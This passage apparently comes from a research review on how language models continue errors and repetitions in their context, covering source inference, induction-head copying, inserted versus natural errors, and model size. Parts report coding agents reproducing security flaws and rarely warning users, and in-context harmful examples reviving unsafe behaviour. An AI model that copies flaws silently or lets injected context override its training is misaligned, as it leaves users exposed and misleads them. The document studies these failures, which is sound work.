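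This seems to conflict with the 2021 Codex result, in which bugs in unrelated functions led to worse code. Part of the explanation may be the type of bug. Almost any function with a loop can count one step too many, but only a program that queries a database can have a flawed query. Codex may have been repeating types of mistake that also fit the new problem. The neighbouring applications also passed all their functional tests, so the agents were reading insecure code that otherwise worked, and the experiment didn't measure the effect of ordinary bugs.

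When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own insecure C and C++ code for bugs, the agents named the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate copy of the conversation why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project that had a similar flaw. A model's explanation of its own output isn't strong evidence by itself, but here it is consistent with what happened when the researchers changed the similar code. The agents rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of cases, and three of the five agents never did.

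In these experiments, the researchers controlled which flaws the agents read. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) instead compares agents building on an earlier change by another agent with agents building on one by a human. Across four benchmarks and four frontier models, building on agents' code lowered the success rate more often than building on human code did, though the effect varied by model and type of task. Common measures of code quality didn't explain the difference well. The clearest sign of trouble in the agents' code was a slight shift in its behaviour. The study covers only one change built on another, so it can't show whether such problems accumulate over many changes.

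Messy code that works correctly seems to be much less harmful than buggy code. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran 660 trials with the agent Claude Code on pairs of projects that behaved the same but differed in tidiness. The pass rate didn't change, but the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on the cleaner code. The researchers work for SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality.

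## Why does a model continue the errors and repetitions in its context?

If three functions in a file have bugs, there is some reason to expect a bug in the fourth, because the same person probably wrote it. A language model trained to predict files like this should therefore assign a higher probability to buggy code in the fourth function. When the model writes that function itself, it uses the same probabilities to choose the code, so the earlier bugs can lead it to write another.

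This explanation, source inference, treats errors as evidence about where the text comes from. Two other explanations don't involve any estimate of reliability. The model may have internal parts that look for an earlier match to the current text and copy whatever came next. Or errors may make the context so unlike the training data that all the model's predictions get worse, which is the idea behind exposure bias. The explanations make different predictions:

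| Explanation | The same mistake again | Different mistakes | Effect of odd but correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source inference | more likely | more likely | little |
| Copying | more likely | no change | the model copies it too |
| Unfamiliar context | no more likely than other mistakes | more likely | more mistakes |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Source inference describes a pattern in the model's predictions, and copying is a mechanism inside the model that could produce part of that pattern.

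### Careful and careless writers

Sinha and colleagues favour a form of source inference to explain the drop in accuracy at turn 100. A model is trained largely to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after many errors the most likely continuation contains another error. They describe the result as a drift towards "a personality that makes errors".

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose 95% of writers are careful and get 1% of answers wrong, while the other 5% are careless and get 20% wrong. Before seeing any answers, a reader should expect an error rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. The reader then sees ten answers, two of which are wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the writer is careless is now

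(0.05 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸) / (0.05 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ + 0.95 × 0.01² × 0.99⁸) ≈ 79%

The predicted error rate for the next answer is 0.79 × 20% + 0.21 × 1%, or about 16%.

| Errors in ten answers | Probability that the writer is careless | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 13% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 79% | 16% |
| 3 | 99% | 20% |

The next question is equally hard in every row, and only the estimate of who is answering changes. A model that continued the text faithfully would therefore make more errors, even on questions it could answer correctly.

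With a longer history, the predicted error rate in this example jumps suddenly. After 99 answers, it is 4% if seven were wrong and 17% if eight were, and it never exceeds 20%. Sinha and colleagues instead found that accuracy kept falling as they made more of the history wrong. But their finding only rules out the assumption that there are two kinds of writer. If every error rate from 0% to 100% were equally likely beforehand, the predicted chance of an error after k errors in n answers would be (k + 1) / (n + 2), which is close to the share of earlier answers that were wrong. Source inference can fit many different curves, depending on the probabilities the model initially assigns to different error rates, so a good fit is only weak evidence for it.

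### In-context learning as inference

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context, with no change to its parameters. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model does this by inferring a hidden concept that the examples share. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea into a formula for the probability of the next example after n examples of the same kind:

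P(next example) = Σ ρₘ pₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σ ρₘ pₘⁿ

The sums run over every task m that the model might be continuing. Task m has probability ρₘ before any examples, and pₘ is the probability of such an example under that task. If the tasks are the careful and careless writers and the example is an error, the chance of an error rises from 2% to 11% after one error and to 19% after two in a row.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues first tested a version of the formula on small models trained on artificial text from five known sources. They fitted it to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. Its average error (relative to the mean) was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three formulas with no Bayesian basis. But when they fitted all four formulas to seven real models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average errors were all between 0.160 and 0.168. They therefore conclude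 that the models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian inference, but they don't claim to have proved that models use it.

In the same study, instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, lowered the initial probability of unsafe behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, but enough examples in the context still brought the behaviour back. If errors work the same way, training a model to be accurate would lower the initial probability of errors, but a long run of errors in the context would still raise it.

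In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled the context of Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular persona, such as a narcissist. Each question asked whether a statement was something the assistant would say. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model couldn't match the persona simply by repeating an earlier answer. With more exchanges, the probability of an answer that matched the persona rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, much like the error rate in the table above.

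The researchers also pushed the model towards or away from each persona by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. Their Bayesian formula predicted the results at vector strengths they had not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. However, the formula gives each further example less weight than the one before, whereas an ideal reasoner would weight independent examples equally. The model could also have copied answers from similar statements, saying "yes" to a boast because it had said "yes" to other boasts.

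### Do models estimate how reliable a writer is?

Source inference can explain errors only if models pick up on a writer's reliability as well as personality. A model trained on chess games is a convenient test case, because the moves show how good the players are. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from players above 2050. The probe did much better on the trained model than on an untrained copy, which suggests that the model learned to estimate skill because this helps it predict moves. The paper's hypothesis is that the estimate influences the choice of move in the final layers. If so, the model would play worse when the game so far is full of blunders,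 even if it could find better moves.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Alpaca, an early chat model. A probe could predict from the question alone, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 65%, whether the model's answer would be truthful. This was better than guessing. The researchers then trained the model further on true or false answers and tested it on factually unrelated questions. The table shows the share of answers that they judged truthful:

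| Further training | Other questions from the same set | A separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 7% | 31% |

Training on false answers made the model less truthful even on the separate set, whose questions were not in the training examples, as source inference predicts. The gain on that set from training on true answers was well within the margin of error of about ten points. But further training changes the model's parameters, while self-conditioning doesn't. Joshi and colleagues also studied only widespread misconceptions and excluded blatant errors. A model might well have learned that people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others, without having learned anything similar about mistakes in adding numbers.

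*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds a signal in models' internal activity that shows when their reasoning has gone wrong. But blending in activity from a successful attempt at the same problem didn't repair the failing attempt, and when the researchers used the signal to decide when the model should revise its answer, accuracy fell by 3%. They conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but doesn't control it. This is some evidence against the idea that an internal estimate of reliability causes errors. It isn't decisive, because changing that estimate wouldn't correct an intermediate result the model had already got wrong.

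### How a model copies

The mechanism for copying is better understood. Models read their context through attention heads. At each token, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight and brings in information mainly from those with the highest weights. Two such heads can work together to copy text. Suppose a model has misspelt a name as "Dr Halvorsn" and has just written "Dr" again. Treating each word as one token, the steps are:

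1. A head in an early layer has already copied information about each token into the token after it. "Halvorsn" therefore carries a record that "Dr" came before it.
2. At the new "Dr", a second head looks for tokens that carry this record. It finds "Halvorsn" and gives it a high weight.
3. The second head raises the probability of the token it has found, so the model is more likely to repeat the misspelling.

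The second head is called an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found these heads in small models and argued that in large models they also contribute to in-context learning beyond literal copying. They could therefore be part of how a model does source inference.

These steps work equally well on true, false and meaningless text, which fits the finding that repetition makes even random tokens more probable. Each new copy also gives the head another match, which may be why the probability keeps rising. An unfamiliar context doesn't explain this rise well, because we would expect it to make the model less certain of the next token, and instead the model becomes almost sure of it. Source inference can explain the rise, but only if "text that repeats itself" counts as a kind of source.

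### Wrong labels in the examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested whether models copy errors from earlier text that doesn't match the current text word for word. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as sorting sentences by sentiment. In one version they swapped the labels consistently, so that, for example, every positive sentence was labeled "neutral". With 40 examples, average accuracy over 14 datasets was 28 percentage points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones.

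In tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start, so the wrong labels did not just make it choose among the wrong answers at random. When the researchers swapped only half the labels, accuracy fell by 12 points instead of 28. The model could produce roughly this result either by copying the labels or by estimating how reliable the writer is.

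The researchers also read off the answer the model was leaning towards after each layer. Up to layer 13, accuracy was similar with correct and swapped labels. After that, it improved with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking", because the model would have done better to stop early. They then switched off different parts of the layers after layer 16:

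| What the researchers switched off in GPT-J | Accuracy with swapped labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| The other parts of the late layers | 38.0% | 65.8% |

So most of the harm in GPT-J came from attention to earlier text. The result doesn't hold for every model. In the larger GPT-NeoX, switching off the late attention heads lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 44.4% when the labels were swapped.

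To find the heads responsible, the researchers used a toy task in which the examples gave vegetables the label "sport". When the model had to label "beet", some heads attended to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". These false induction heads match words by category rather than exact wording. Switching off the five heads that did this most, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap across the 14 real datasets. Switching off five random heads had little effect.

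This is strong evidence that copying causes some errors, but more than half the gap remained. Halawi and colleagues may have missed some of the components involved, or switching off whole heads may itself have caused damage. Following consistently swapped labels also may not be a mistake, since the user might want the model to use the words differently. But when the researchers replaced the labels with "A" and "B" in one dataset, the model's early layers behaved differently, so it wasn't treating the swapped labels as arbitrary names.

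### Heads and neurons behind repetition

A model can also copy outdated information from its context. *When Context Changes* (2026) examines cases in which the context updates a value but the model answers with the old one. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, removing the attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of these errors in cases not used to select the heads, compared with 8.7% when random heads from the same layers were removed. However, removing the heads that promoted the current value caused no more errors than removing random ones, so this method doesn't explain how the model gets the answer right.

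The model also made these errors without ignoring the update. One head gave the old value only about 1.3 times as much attention as the current one. In a long history, many earlier values may therefore draw attention away from the correct one.

Attention heads find the text to copy, and other components may then amplify the repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) identified individual neurons that become active during repetition. Switching these neurons off made the model less likely to repeat tokens, and switching them on made it more likely to. In Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers, induction heads were most common in layer 14 and repetition neurons in layer 18. This order suggests that the heads detect a repeat and the neurons respond to it. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), later experiments found that the neurons often act on the output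 of induction heads. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) found patterns of activity across multiple neurons that increase repetition when researchers activate them.

Removing induction heads is an unreliable test of how much they matter. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), switching off one induction head changed little, probably because others did the same job. But switching off more of them easily left Llama 3.1 8B unable to write properly. If a model stops looping for that reason, we learn little about what caused the loop.

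Some loops may not depend on induction heads. The survey describes two mechanisms, which match the distinction in *Repetitions are not all alike* between loops that researchers set up and loops that arise naturally. When the prompt already contains repetition, a specialised group of heads continues it with high confidence. Natural loops appear much earlier in training and have no dedicated mechanism. In these loops, attention concentrates on tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, and the model defaults to repetition because it has no better prediction.

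Duan and colleagues found that loops in thinking models generally begin after the reasoning gets stuck, and that a burst of sentences reconsidering earlier steps usually comes first. Being stuck could produce the first few repeats, giving the model something to copy, and copying could then keep the loop going.

### What training contributes

A model has to learn to copy or to judge a source, and some experiments have changed what it learns. Li and colleagues found that loops correlate with repetition in the training data. They also trained models while often preventing them from attending to repeated words, and these models looped far less. They argue that several earlier remedies worked because they too penalised repetition in the training data in some way. But the experiment doesn't separate learning that text is repetitive from learning to copy, because a model that can't attend to repeated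 words gets less practice at both.

The training data for thinking models may have made the problem worse again. Pipis and colleagues point out that this data contains a lot of backtracking and checking, which repeatedly return the text to the same point. A model trained on this data could learn to return to earlier points without learning when to stop.

Joshi and colleagues tested what kind of training data makes source inference possible. They trained small models from scratch on equations, each labelled with the name of an invented author. Every operation had a true and a false meaning. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, the correct result for 3 and 2 was 5 and the false result was 1. In one version of the data, some authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operation, while others used it at most 20%. In the other version,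 each author was reliable on a different set of operations.

The models could apply what they had learned about an author to operations they hadn't seen that author use, but only when the training data contained a group of generally reliable authors. So if errors in the training data cluster by author, a model can learn that a source that makes one kind of error is likely to make others. Errors in real text probably cluster this way to some extent, since a worksheet with one wrong sum is more likely than a textbook to contain other wrong sums. It is unclear how strong the pattern is for simple arithmetic.

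If a model continues its mistakes because its own output is unfamiliar to it, training it on that output should help. *Pigeonholing* partly tests this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself, yet models trained this way still followed wrong answers in their context. Models whose training conversations also included wrong answers did 43% to 60% better in bad contexts than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

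Practice with its own writing was therefore not enough, and the model needed practice at answering correctly after mistakes. That practice could have worked by making histories containing mistakes familiar, but it could equally have taught the model not to copy a wrong answer or treat it as a reason to give another. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that reinforcement learning may direct thinking models towards getting the task right rather than simply continuing the text.

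### The same mistake or a different one?

Copying explains the results in which models repeated the same mistake. These include the multiple-choice tests, where some models scored below chance, and the coding agents that wrote more of whichever security flaw was in the surrounding code but few extra flaws of other types. Copying by category, as in the "beet" example, might also explain the Game of 24 solutions that resembled a failed draft.

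Cheng and colleagues suggest that attention may cause that resemblance. In a further test, they told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy its answer. Accuracy still fell substantially on most of the problem sets, and the solutions still resembled the draft. So the models weren't simply trusting the draft. Source inference could explain the lower accuracy, since being told that the draft is wrong gives a model little reason to expect better work next, but it doesn't specifically explain why the solutions have a similar structure.

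The best evidence for source inference over copying comes from experiments with harmful advice. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put harmful answers on a narrow topic into the context and then asked models unrelated questions. Some models began to misbehave more broadly, mainly when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue. The effect was weaker when the prompt presented the same answers as evidence to consult. A head that copies matching text has little to copy when the question is new. Source inference would also explain the effect of framing, because someone's previous answers show much more about how they will answer next than a document they consult does. But not all models were susceptible, and the result may not extend to errors such as wrong sums, because giving harmful advice is a much more distinctive trait.

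In Serval's ledger, wrong counts didn't clearly lead to more errors in the codes and sums. This is evidence against a broad form of source inference, in which a model treats any error as a sign of a careless writer.

The running-total result is the hardest to explain. Repeating an old total can't be the cause, because that would lead to as many errors after a correct history as after a wrong one. The model could still be copying an earlier wrong change when a word repeats, predicting more errors because the earlier ones suggest an unreliable source, or reacting to numbers that no longer look like a running total.

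The experiments on attention heads don't show why a model continues the errors and repetitions in its context, because they used other tasks and mostly small or older models. Giving a model a history of correct totals in an odd format, such as "0046" for 46, would test whether unfamiliar text alone can cause errors. If accuracy stayed high, comparing repeated words with new ones would separate copying from inference about what kind of source the text came from.

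## Does it matter whether the mistake is the model's own?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers inserted the mistakes and presented them as the model's earlier work, but self-conditioning concerns errors that a model really made. The errors came from several places:

| Who made the errors | Examples |
|---|---|
| Researchers, who chose wrong answers | Running totals, multiple-choice tests |
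| The same model, in separate attempts | Spatial reasoning and programming-contest problems |
| A few strong models, sometimes including the one tested | Drafts for the Game of 24 |
| People | Buggy functions |
| The same model, in the same run | Ordinary ledger runs, false claims that defend a wrong answer |

Only the experiments in the last row study natural errors in the place where the model made them. It is also hardest in those experiments to show that one error caused the next.

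A model's only record of what it wrote is the text in its context. If two histories contain exactly the same tokens, the model computes the same probabilities for the next token, no matter who wrote them. Whether an error is the model's own can therefore matter in only two ways. First, a chat history labels each message as the user's or the model's, and the same error may have a different effect under each label. Second, the mistakes a model makes naturally may differ from the ones researchers insert.

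### Wrong answers from the user

*Pigeonholing* compares the two labels on spatial reasoning problems. In one version, the model's two previous turns contained a wrong answer. In the other, the user asked the question once and added the same wrong answer after the words "I think the correct answer is". Accuracy fell by an average of 37% after the model's errors and 39% after the user's. These are relative falls, and the similar averages hide differences between the models:

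| Model | No error | Wrong answer in two earlier turns | Wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model's error appears twice and the user's only once. The study's coding test is even less balanced, with five wrong solutions from the model against one from the user.

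A better comparison uses one error of each kind. The researchers did this with three small models and averaged the accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | No error | One from the model | One from the user | Five from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 28.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 21.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 49.3% |

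One error from the user did more harm than one from the model in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3 4B, one user error did about as much harm as five errors labeled as the model's own. But the label may not be the reason, because the user's error is also part of the current question and the user presents it as an opinion, which may make the model more likely to agree.

Models also differ in whose mistakes they copy more. When the user suggested a wrong answer to the graduate-level science questions, 89% of Qwen2.5 3B's wrong answers matched the suggestion. When the model instead had two wrong turns of its own in the conversation, 58% matched the injected answer. For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 47% with the user's suggestion and 87% with its own wrong turns.

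On controversial claims, a model's own earlier answers influenced it more than the user's opinion did. The researchers used 56 claims, such as the claim that employers should be allowed to monitor employees through tracking. They asked each model for a yes or no 50 times to find its usual stance, then put the opposite stance in the context. Without the opposite stance in the context, fewer than 5% of answers went against the usual one. The share rose to 28% when the opposite stance appeared as the model's earlier answer and to 18% when the user expressed it.

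Here too, the model's supposed answer appeared twice and the user's view once, so repetition may explain some or all of the difference. The difference also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its stance in 40% of answers after seeing its supposed earlier answers and in 25% after seeing the user's view, while GPT-4.1 did so in 21% and 20%.

These claims have no correct answer, so a reversal isn't necessarily a mistake, and a model that seems to have said "no" twice has some reason to stay consistent. This may explain why Claude reversed its stance so often, even though wrong answers under its own label barely affected its spatial reasoning. With a spatial problem, the model can check an earlier answer against the problem itself.

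### Errors in an answer the model has to continue

A model's own label seems to do much more harm when the error is in the answer that the model is still writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 open non-thinking models with the same errors in two places. For example, the question might be what 1 + 1 is, and the error "The answer is 3." In one version, this sentence began the model's own answer, and the model could continue from there. In the other, it followed the question in the user's message, and the model began a new answer. Tsui then measured how often the models arrived at the correct answer:

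| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's answer | Error in the model's answer, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school mathematics problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder mathematics problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two columns the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

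blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error came from the user, but 42.7% when the error was in its own answer. Its blind spot on these questions was 57%. The average blind spot for the 14 open models across the three sets was 64.5%. Thinking models had a small blind spot or even a negative one. A negative blind spot means the model did better when the error was in its own answer.

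So the non-thinking models could correct many errors that they left alone in their own answers. But the two versions differ in more than the label. "The answer is 3." is already a complete answer, so a model that continues from it may stop there. A model that reads the same sentence in a user's message has to write a reply, and it can work out the answer again. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the position in the conversation.

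The results in the last column suggest that position matters a lot. Adding the word "Wait" left the error under the model's label, but accuracy recovered to near or above the level for errors in the user's message. But "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, so it does more than keep the model writing. *Pigeonholing* also suggests that position matters. In both of its versions the model started a new turn, and labelling the mistake as the model's own generally did no more harm to accuracy than labelling it as the user's.

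Tsui also found that, in two of the models, internal activity at the last token of the error differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the model's own answer or in the user's message. Tsui averaged this difference and subtracted it while Llama 3.1 8B was processing an error in its own answer. Accuracy on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. A random change of the same size had no effect. The model therefore represents something about where the error is, and this affects whether it corrects the error. Adding "Wait" barely changed the same part of the model's activity, so "Wait" must work mostly in another way.

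### Can models tell that someone inserted the text?

Experiments that insert errors into a model's text could underestimate the effect of the model's own errors if the model can detect that someone else wrote the inserted ones and disregards them. They could also overestimate the effect, because unfamiliar text might itself disrupt the model's predictions.

Larger chat models respond differently to their own writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave each model all the answers to read. Every model was more certain of the next token when it read its own answers than when it read another model's. The difference in certainty was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. Llama 3.1 70B showed this difference only after being trained as an assistant.

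In a separate test, G. and Lindsey found that adding a less expected token to the context made the model less certain of the next token. This is one possible reason why arbitrary wrong totals might affect a model more than its own mistakes, which are probably less surprising to it. However, the test measured uncertainty, not errors. A less certain model might make more mistakes, or it might be more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

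Models can sometimes also report that text isn't theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently. They inserted text favouring the option the model hadn't chosen, let the model continue, and then asked whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 reported this for 35% of the inserted reasoning passages but only 9% of the inserted complete turns, the form most experiments on errors use. It never did so for text it had written itself.

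Models almost never mention a replaced turn unless prompted. When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in a conversation and asked 14 models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the change.

Recognising inserted text was also largely separate from refusing to follow it. After a complete inserted turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the turn as inserted in 28% of cases. When the researchers had a different model reword the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models identified it much more often but weren't consistently more likely to reject it. Whether a model rejected the text depended mainly on whether the text contradicted its preference.

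This suggests that recognition doesn't greatly distort experiments in which a model reads complete inserted turns and answers directly. The evidence is indirect, because a preference can't be wrong in the way a sum can. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". The model could report the insertion because the topic didn't match the one it had selected while reading the question. This way of recognising inserted text may not work for errors, because a wrong number in a sum doesn't change the topic.

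Models' reports of authorship are also unreliable when the work contains mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to label a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. A model may therefore attribute its own failed runs to another source.

### Mistakes the model really made

Like the common mistakes that researchers injected on the spatial problems, a model's natural errors may well recur even in a new conversation, so a repeat doesn't show that the first error had any influence.

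Tsui also took natural errors from three small models and showed them to the same models as part of a user's message. The models then reached the correct answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases across the sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 9.9% of its own errors on one collection of mathematics problems, compared with 65.2% of the inserted errors in the school problems. Part of the gap comes from difficulty, since the natural errors were all on problems that the model had failed. But leaving out the two hardest sources in that collection raised the 9.9% to only 12.4%.

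The average blind spot of 64.5% therefore doesn't measure how many of its own mistakes a model would correct if they came from someone else. Tsui treats the lower figures as the minimum share of natural errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even some of these successes may have nothing to do with the user's label, because a model can get a question right on a second attempt by chance. Asking the same questions again without the error would have shown how often that happens.

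*Pigeonholing* includes a test in which small models answered the same question three times in a row, with their own earlier answers in the context. On the science questions, Qwen2.5 3B's score rose from 28.8% to 34.3% and then 36.9%, while two inserted wrong answers had lowered it to 20.7%. The reported scores never fall from one attempt to the next for any model on either set of questions, which suggests that the researchers counted a question as solved once any attempt was correct. If so, the scores could not fall, and the rise would not show that natural errors are harmless. Qwen2.5 3B would have corrected only about 8% of its wrong first answers on the second attempt.

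Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that a model's own output can do harm. They had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answer repeatedly, starting each round from the previous answer, whether right or wrong. Average accuracy gradually declined, so the model must have turned correct answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. The decline doesn't show that the wrong answers did the damage, because repeated revision can also spoil correct ones. GPT-OSS-20B was also among the models that other models' drafts harmed most, so it may not be typical.

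An error doesn't have to be the model's own to cause more errors, and these studies give no good reason to think that models starting a new turn stick to their own mistakes more than to anyone else's. We can learn something about natural errors from experiments with inserted ones, because identical text has the same effect whoever wrote it. But the size of the effect is uncertain for natural errors, since the model may assign them a higher probability than inserted ones, and they tend to occur where the model is already weak.

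A more direct test would give a model wrong attempts at the same problems, some its own and some another model's, all labeled the same way. The contextual drag experiments come close, because some of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested had also supplied drafts. Separating the results by which model wrote each draft would show whether a model's own failed attempts harm its answers more than another model's do.

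## Do larger models suffer less?

A larger model can do better than a smaller one on a long task by making fewer mistakes while its history is free of them, or by losing less accuracy once its history contains mistakes. There is good evidence for the first. The evidence for the second is mixed and depends partly on how researchers measure the loss of accuracy.

The two can even move in opposite directions. In the earlier invented model of the running-total task, the long-run share of wrong turns was the error rate with a clean history divided by (1 − b), where b is the strength of self-conditioning:

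| Invented model | Error rate with a clean history | b | Long-run share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Large, equally susceptible | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1% |
| Large, more susceptible | 0.5% | 0.8 | 2.5% |

The last model is affected more by its errors than the small one but makes only a quarter as many. So a model that does well on long tasks may still be very susceptible to errors in its context.

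### Four measures of the same loss

Cheng and colleagues tested two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on problems from AIME 2024. One wrong draft lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 67.5% to 53.1% and the larger model's from 83.8% to 67.5%. Which of them suffered less depends on the measure:

| Measure | 7B | 32B | Less affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the wrong draft | 53.1% | 67.5% | 32B |
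| Fall in percentage points | 14.4 | 16.3 | 7B |
| Fall relative to clean-slate accuracy | 21% | 19% | 32B |
| Error rate with the draft ÷ error rate without it | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7B |

The first row matters most for choosing a model, but it combines the model's skill with its susceptibility to its own earlier mistakes and repetitions. The last two rows lead to different conclusions because one compares successes and the other compares failures. If a model rarely fails, a few extra mistakes can double its error rate while barely changing its success rate.

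For errors that feed back over a long run, the most useful measure is the drop in accuracy in percentage points, because it corresponds to b. But this measure makes weak models look robust, since they have little accuracy to lose. On AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell only 2.9 points, from 7.2% to 4.3%, but that was 40% of its accuracy.

### Running totals

Sinha and colleagues found that larger models had longer horizons in both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The gains didn't seem to shrink with size, but they tested at most four sizes per family and didn't try to fit a formula. Because a run's horizon ends at its first mistake, this result supports only the claim that larger models make their first mistake later.

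One possible explanation is that a larger model contains several circuits that do the same job and average out each other's mistakes. Sinha and colleagues imitated this by having Gemma 3 12B answer each turn several times and keeping the most common answer, which helped only slightly. But voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time, so the small gain doesn't rule out the explanation.

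In the test with rewritten histories, larger models were more accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But even the three nearly perfect models above 200 billion parameters lost accuracy as the rate of inserted errors rose. Greater size therefore largely removed long-context degradation over 100 turns, but it did not remove self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues write in the caption of their graph that scaling "increases" self-conditioning, but in the text they claim only that scaling doesn't mitigate it. The data support the weaker claim. A model that starts near 100% has more accuracy to lose, so a bigger drop doesn't by itself show greater susceptibility. If a small model fell from 60% to 40% and a large one from 98% to 70%, the large one would lose more points but a smaller share of its accuracy.

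The largest models also had only 20 to 50 runs each. If each run supplied one answer at turn 100, 20 correct answers out of 20 would be consistent with a true accuracy as low as 83%. The margin of error on a measured accuracy of 80% would be about 18 percentage points with 20 runs and 11 with 50.

Larger models are better at predicting the most likely continuation of a text, which Sinha and colleagues give as a reason to expect stronger self-conditioning in them. But the larger the model, the less closely inserted errors may resemble the ones it makes itself. G. and Lindsey found that models were more certain when reading their own text, and that this extra certainty grew with model size, reaching 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token at about 70 billion parameters.

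### Pairs from the same family

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences in training. These are the results for three such pairs on AIME 2024, with the 95% intervals that Cheng and colleagues report:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 51.9% ± 1.5 | 17.5% ± 1.6 | 34.4 | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.3% ± 1.7 | 43.8% ± 0.5 | 22.5 | 34% |
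| Qwen3 8B | 55.6% ± 2.1 | 30.6% ± 0.9 | 25.0 | 45% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.0% ± 2.1 | 41.3% ± 0.8 | 23.8 | 37% |
| Nemotron 7B | 67.5% ± 1.3 | 53.1% ± 1.2 | 14.4 | 21% |
| Nemotron 32B | 83.8% ± 1.8 | 67.5% ± 1.3 | 16.3 | 19% |

The reported intervals are too narrow. Each percentage comes from 16 attempts at each of ten problems, or 160 answers. With a wrong draft, GPT-OSS 120B got 70 of them right. The most consistent way to do that would be to solve four problems every time and a fifth in 6 of 16 attempts. Even then, chance variation on the fifth problem would give an interval of about ±2.4 points, not the reported ±0.5. Treating all 160 answers as independent gives intervals of about ±6 to ±8 points.

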